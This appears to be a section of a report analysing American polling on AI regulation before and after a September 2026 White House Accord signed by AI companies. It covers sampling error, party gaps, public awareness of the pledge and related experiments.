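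## What happened to public opinion around the 2026 White House Accord

Large majorities of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI both before six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 and in the weeks after. It is less clear whether the Accord moved opinion by a few points, because pollsters seldom asked the same question shortly before and after the signing, and most of their samples were too small to detect a change of that size.

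### Polls from before and after the signing

Some of the polls published just after the signing measured opinion before it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The interviews ended two days before the signing, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC also measured opinion before the signing. Labow (2026) published the results on 8 October in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, but the interviews took place in September. About eight in ten adults said that the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control.

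Two polls clearly took place after the accord was signed. Reuters/Ipsos interviewed people from the day after the signing until 5 October, as CNA reported. The University of Georgia telephoned likely Georgia voters from 7 to 15 October for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). A third poll, by Harvard CAPS/Harris, probably included at least some interviews from before the signing, because MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported it on 2 October.

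| Interviews | Who answered | What they supported or believed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the Accord** | | | |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | AI companies should have to meet independent safety benchmarks, even if this slows development | 86% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | They don't trust the leaders of AI companies | 74% |
| AP-NORC, September | Adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
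| **Close to the signing** | | | |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris, reported 2 October | Voters | A bipartisan government agency should regulate AI | 74% |
| **After the Accord** | | | |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 30 September–5 October | 3,526 registered voters | Stricter government regulation of AI | 80% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans |
| University of Georgia, 7–15 October | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | The government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | Nearly 70%; 82% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans |

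Each row has a different question, so the apparent effect of the Accord depends on which polls are compared. In March, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, according to OODA Loop's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*. Comparing that with the figure of nearly 70% in Georgia would suggest that the Accord reassured a few people. But Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* put support for government regulation at nearly two-thirds of voters a week before the signing, and compared with that, the Georgia figure seems to show a slight rise in demand.

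Differences in question wording can easily change poll results more than one could expect a pledge to. In March, 65% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed a new AI data centre in their community. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found only 49% opposed to new data centres in their area, but its respondents could also say they were neutral, and 30% did. Evidently, some people who oppose a data centre when they have to take a side will say they are neutral if given the option.

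A later poll has a different wording problem. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on 30 October that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. On the day of the Accord, Trump had ordered government documents to call AI "super intelligence", so some respondents may have been thinking of a hypothetical machine cleverer than any human, and others of the chatbots they already use.

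### How small a change a poll can detect

Even with identical questions, two polls will differ by chance, because each pollster reaches different people. If two polls each interview n people, and a share p of the public supports a law, the difference between the results has to exceed about

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation by the usual 95% standard. With 1,000 people in each poll and 70% support, this comes to 4 points. A pollster who found 70% support in September and 67% in October could not say whether anybody had changed their mind.

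Changes in the party gap are harder to detect because the comparison involves four smaller groups, Democrats and Republicans in each of two polls. With about 400 people in each group, and support of 80% among Democrats and 60% among Republicans, the gap has to change by nearly 9 points to be detectable. If each party is evenly split, it has to change by closer to 10 points.

Real polls do somewhat worse than this. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population, and this costs precision. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.68, which means that its 1,330 respondents provided about as much precision as 790 people in a simple random sample. If other polls lose as much, their thresholds rise by about 30%:

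| Comparison between two polls | Smallest detectable change, simple random samples | With Annenberg's design effect |
|---|---|---|
| Total support, 1,000 people per poll | 4.0 points | 5.2 points |
| Total support, 3,500 people per poll | 2.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Party gap, 400 people per party in each poll | 8.8 points | 11.4 points |
| Party gap, 1,400 people per party in each poll | 4.7 points | 6.1 points |

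Opinion must change by more than these thresholds for two polls to detect the change reliably. When it has changed by exactly the amount in the table, the two polls will show a significant difference only about half the time.

The Reuters/Ipsos sample was large enough to detect a fairly small change in total support, but doing so would have required an equally large poll with the same questions in mid-September. The earlier results Reuters offered for comparison came from August 2025.

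### Questions that pollsters repeated

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025. The summer's break-ins and the Accord both happened in the fourteen months between the two polls. Perhaps neither had much effect on this fear, or perhaps a rise and a fall cancelled each other out.

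The share of voters who thought the government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes did rise, from 49% to 57%. That is a large shift, but there is little reason to connect it to the Accord, because this use of AI is not among the dangers the Accord names.

Quinnipiac last repeated its questions before the Accord, but the answers show how opinion was already changing. In April 2025, 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026 it was 55%, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. In September it was 53%, a difference within the margin of error, so the big change on this question came before the summer's incidents. But opposition to a local data centre rose from 65% in March to 72% in September, more than sampling error would easily explain. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans'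 attitudes toward AI had worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults had become particularly sceptical.

A rise in support after the Accord might only continue a trend that started in 2025, so anyone reading a later poll needs to compare it with where these trends were already heading, as Stockwell did with the independence votes.

Voters' confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI has barely changed through several rounds of pledges. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported in January that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had been largely consistent since 2023. That period included the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the repeal of Biden's executive order.

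The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has a better baseline than most. It asked its core AI questions of 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, and published the answers by party. A third wave with the same questions would allow a comparison of opinion before and after the signing, although the break-ins and an election would also fall in the long gap between the second and third waves.

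### Whether the parties moved apart

At first glance, the party gap seems to have widened after the Accord. In April, Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026) reported that 65% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans supported significant regulation, a gap of 14 points. In May, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) found a 6-point gap on whether regulation should protect the public or promote innovation. In mid-September, *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, found a 7-point gap on a similar question. The two polls after the Accord found gaps of 19 and 21 points.

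The other poll questions with results by party can help test whether the Accord hardened views on both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the AP-NORC results by party, and WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) gives Quinnipiac's on data centres.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
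|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the Accord** | | | |
| Significant regulation of AI (Verasight, April) | 65% | 51% | 14 |
| Protecting the public over promoting innovation (Fox News, May) | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Safety over innovation (*Trump and AI*, September) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |
| Against a data centre in their community (Quinnipiac, September) | 85% | 55% | 30 |
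| **After the Accord** | | | |
| Stricter government regulation (Reuters/Ipsos) | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Limits on building data centres (Reuters/Ipsos) | 69% | 43% | 26 |
| Government should do more, rather than self-regulation (Georgia) | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| Against more data centres (Georgia) | 79% | 47% | 32 |

The partisan gap was already about 25 to 30 points on two questions before the signing. On data centres, where the questions before and after are most alike, it was 30 points before the signing and 26 and 32 points after it. Most of the apparent widening therefore seems to come from differences in what the polls asked. The small gaps are on whether safety matters more than innovation, while both polls after the Accord asked about government regulation, which Republicans have other reasons to dislike.

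Pollsters with an interest in a law tend to stress small partisan gaps. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, called partisan differences "negligible" in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), citing a June poll in which voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative offered. A 19-point gap is not negligible, though the description may well be right for the questions the institute asked.

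One result counts against a strong version of the hardening view. In the days after a Republican president had gathered the industry's leaders and praised self-regulation, 61% of Republican voters told Reuters/Ipsos that they supported stricter regulation. A third of them said his administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all. If Republicans were quick to adopt their leader's position on AI, both shares should have been lower. But there is no comparable poll from the week before, so support for stricter regulation could have fallen, for example from 65%.

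Republican opinion may also be less settled than these majorities suggest. In *Trump and AI*, 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure. Among Democrats, 86% disapproved. That is a 68-point gap in disapproval, among the same respondents who were 7 points apart on safety. If people come to see the Accord as Trump's policy rather than a promise by companies, opinion of it could split by party even if they still agree about safety.

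### The break-ins and the election

Demand for regulation was already high before people knew about the summer's break-ins, although the break-ins look like the most obvious reason for the high demand in September. On 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported that 89% of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. In September, Quinnipiac found similar support, 86%, for independent benchmarks.

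Support at this level has little room to grow. The break-ins could have made people want a law much more urgently without increasing the number who say they support one. A question about basic safety checks is therefore a poor way to measure whether the Accord raised demand, although it could still detect a large fall. A question about something stricter or more costly would be more informative. Verasight found 80% in favour of letting the federal government block a risky system, which is nine points lower but still leaves limited room for an increase.

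The election is harder to separate from the Accord because the campaign peaked in the weeks that matter. Claims Journal reports that candidates from both parties were running against AI expansion. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on the day of the signing, 71% of voters said they preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. A voter who became more supportive of regulation in October may have been responding to a local candidate who had never mentioned the Accord.

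Pollsters disagree about whether one party was benefiting from the AI issue. Rasmussen gave Democrats a significant advantage on AI, while the AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party had one. Rasmussen interviewed voters and AP-NORC interviewed all adults, and people who seldom vote may have no opinion about which party handles AI better. If Democrats did have an advantage on AI by October, Republicans had a partisan reason to back away from regulation, regardless of the accord six companies had signed.

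It is also unclear whether AI mattered enough to most voters for a campaign about it to change many minds. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported on a September poll in which 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last of 13 issues. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who campaigns for AI safety rules and presumably hoped AI would rank higher. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 voters surveyed in late May and early June thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

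A voter can say that stricter AI guardrails would make a candidate more attractive and still vote based on the cost of living. By the definition of salience used here, attention to AI had grown by September, but its importance relative to other issues remained low. Repeating the September ranking would help show whether the signing changed that.

### How many people had heard of the Accord

A pledge can change the minds of people who have never heard of it only indirectly, through what others say about AI. The best measurement of how far news of a pledge travels comes from a study of cage-free eggs. *The Transition to Cage-Free Eggs* (Caputo, Lusk and colleagues, 2023), which the egg and food industries supported, surveyed 961 American consumers. It found that 56% did not know whether their grocery store had pledged to sell only cage-free eggs, and 19% believed that it had. The largest American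 retailers, including Walmart and Kroger, had made such pledges, in Walmart's case nearly seven years before the study came out.

Caputo and colleagues found a high level of support for retailers making these pledges, so consumers' ignorance of them was not a sign of opposition. People can therefore approve of a kind of promise in a poll without knowing whether the companies they deal with every week have made it.

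The comparison with the Accord is imperfect. A president announced the Accord in front of the national press, a far more prominent announcement than any grocer's egg policy receives. The egg question was also harder, since it is easier to have heard that some AI companies signed something at the White House than to know a particular shop's policy. On the other hand, shoppers see egg cartons all the time, while hardly anyone sees an AI company's internal controls.

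Early coverage gave the public little information about the accord. The National's *Trump, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk try to calm voter fears* (2026), published on the day of the signing, reported that executives had signed a "morally binding" agreement but that Trump had not provided details. People who read no later coverage would know about a lunch and a promise, but not about the outside auditors.

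Many Americans also know little about the people who signed the Accord. In a January poll published by the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026), 44% had no opinion of OpenAI's Sam Altman, compared with 18% for Mark Zuckerberg. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, has been in the news much less than Altman. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 53% of adults said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI.

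Tech Oversight's poll included a question about a similar event, Trump's dinner for technology executives in September 2025. Given a choice between two descriptions of such events, 42% of respondents said they let companies exert undue influence on policymakers. The pollster first told respondents about the dinner, so the result measures how people react to the news, not how many had heard it. A comparable question about the Accord would probably also find plenty of suspicion, including among people who first heard of it from the pollster.

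Suppose that one in five Americans heard of the Accord and that half of those believed it. Suppose also that belief lowered their support for a law by 15 points, in the middle of the range suggested by the experiments on tuna and other environmental issues. Support in the whole population would then fall by

0.2 × 0.5 × 15 = 1.5 points.

To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a pollster would need two simple random samples of nearly 15,000 people each, one before the signing and one after. None of the polls above comes close to that size. So even if the Accord had the full effect those experiments suggest on everyone who heard and believed it, the published polls would probably look just as they do.

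The awareness figures are invented, but a pollster could find the true ones cheaply by asking people whether they have heard of the Accord and what they think it requires. Comparing the opinions of people who have and haven't heard of it would still not reveal its effect, because people who follow AI news probably differed from the rest before the signing.

### What people want from companies and from the government

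The polls also give some idea of how a pledge might affect people who do hear of it. Defenders of self-regulation could point to Verasight's April survey, in which 43% of voters said that the companies developing AI should be responsible for its safety, while 28% chose the government and 26% an independent third party. In a Fox News poll in May, 54% said that the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51% said the same of the federal government.

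In the same Verasight survey, 91% supported at least some government regulation, so holding companies responsible doesn't mean accepting a pledge in place of a law. One Republican told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that regulation has "got to be dual", with both companies and the government accountable. When the Georgia pollsters asked people to compare government regulation with self-regulation, nearly seven in ten wanted more government regulation.

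Trust in the companies was low well before the Accord. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports a December 2025 poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, in which 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to prioritize safety adequately. In Verasight's July survey, 43% thought regulations drafted by the industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. The Accord is open to the same suspicion because Zuckerberg drafted it.

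Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no significant relationship between people's trust in technology firms and their support for regulating AI, so this distrust may not keep demand for a law high as it does in the worked example. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation. Distrust might still increase support by making people see AI as riskier, and an analysis that accounts for perceived risk separately would hide some of that effect.

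The paper's main contribution is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary. Each proposal prioritized either safety or innovation, put either the government or technology firms in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters to people without asking about it directly.

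Respondents preferred government authority to self-regulation by only around 3 points, about a quarter of the 12-point advantage that proposals putting safety first had over those putting innovation first. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government authority, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Respondents as a whole favoured government authority for AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace.

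Nearly seven in ten voters in the Georgia poll chose government regulation over self-regulation when the question covered only that choice. In this experiment, people also had to consider what the rules were for, and who ran them mattered much less than whether they put safety first. This gives some support to the view that pledges can reduce demand for law, because a person who mainly wants safety might accept it from a company. However, like the tuna experiment, this one didn't test credibility. Proposals that put safety first did so by definition, so people didn't have to judge whether a promise of safety would be kept.

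### Whether arguing about AI divides people

On the hardening view, a signing ceremony followed by attacks from the other party will polarize the public. An experiment by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, gives reason to doubt this. They presented competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation to respondents in the United States, Germany and Italy, 11,418 in all, then measured their policy preferences and whether they signed petitions on Change.org.

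The narratives shifted preferences in the expected directions but made people less likely to act politically. They also reduced support for the more extreme petitions, which Battiston and colleagues interpret as lower polarisation. Signing a petition takes more effort than ticking a box in a survey, so these results are better evidence of what people would do than most polls are.

If the same happened with the Accord, its critics and defenders could change what people want while making them less likely to campaign for it. The dispute would then look settled, because there would be fewer petitions and quieter activists, even though nobody had become satisfied. However, the narratives were about jobs and the economy, and the researchers published their results in March, before the break-ins. People may feel helpless when the argument is about AI taking their jobs, but not when it is about auditors.

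Politicians may divide over AI sooner than the public does. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when support for AI rules usually crossed party lines. They surveyed 129 legislative offices and followed legislative debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four things that can turn a new issue into a partisan one:

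- **How people define the problem.** A new technical danger might not divide the parties, while racial bias in policing already does.
- **Which policy tools they propose.** A study or a reporting duty raises fewer objections than a new regulator.
- **Who takes part.** Academics often had credibility with both parties, whereas groups that people associate with one side, including technology executives, can provoke the other.
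- **Which existing policy area the issue joins.** AI in natural disaster planning is less contentious than AI in criminal justice.

The Accord treats AI safety as a technical problem and uses about the mildest tools available, which should keep disagreement low. But its participants were technology executives and a Republican president, so Democrats had reason to be suspicious of it regardless of what the text required.

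Jacobson and colleagues also found that early agreement on "soft" measures gave way to disputes once legislators turned to stronger tools. The agreement between the parties in a September poll may therefore end if legislators propose a bill with penalties, as happened with Idaho's mask mandate.

Only about 2% of the legislators contacted answered the survey, and the case studies cover only bills that became law, which probably had more support from both parties than bills that failed. The research also predates the first White House commitments, so it can't show how a company's pledge affected anyone.

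None of these three studies showed people a pledge by AI companies and then measured their support for a law, and nobody else seems to have run an AI version of the tuna experiment. Some poll questions come close. In June, the AI Policy Institute (2026) began one by telling respondents that the federal government had been working with major AI companies to let government experts test the most advanced AI. But the answers don't show whether hearing about this arrangement changed how much people want a law. Measuring that would require asking a random half of the respondents the same question without mentioning the arrangement.
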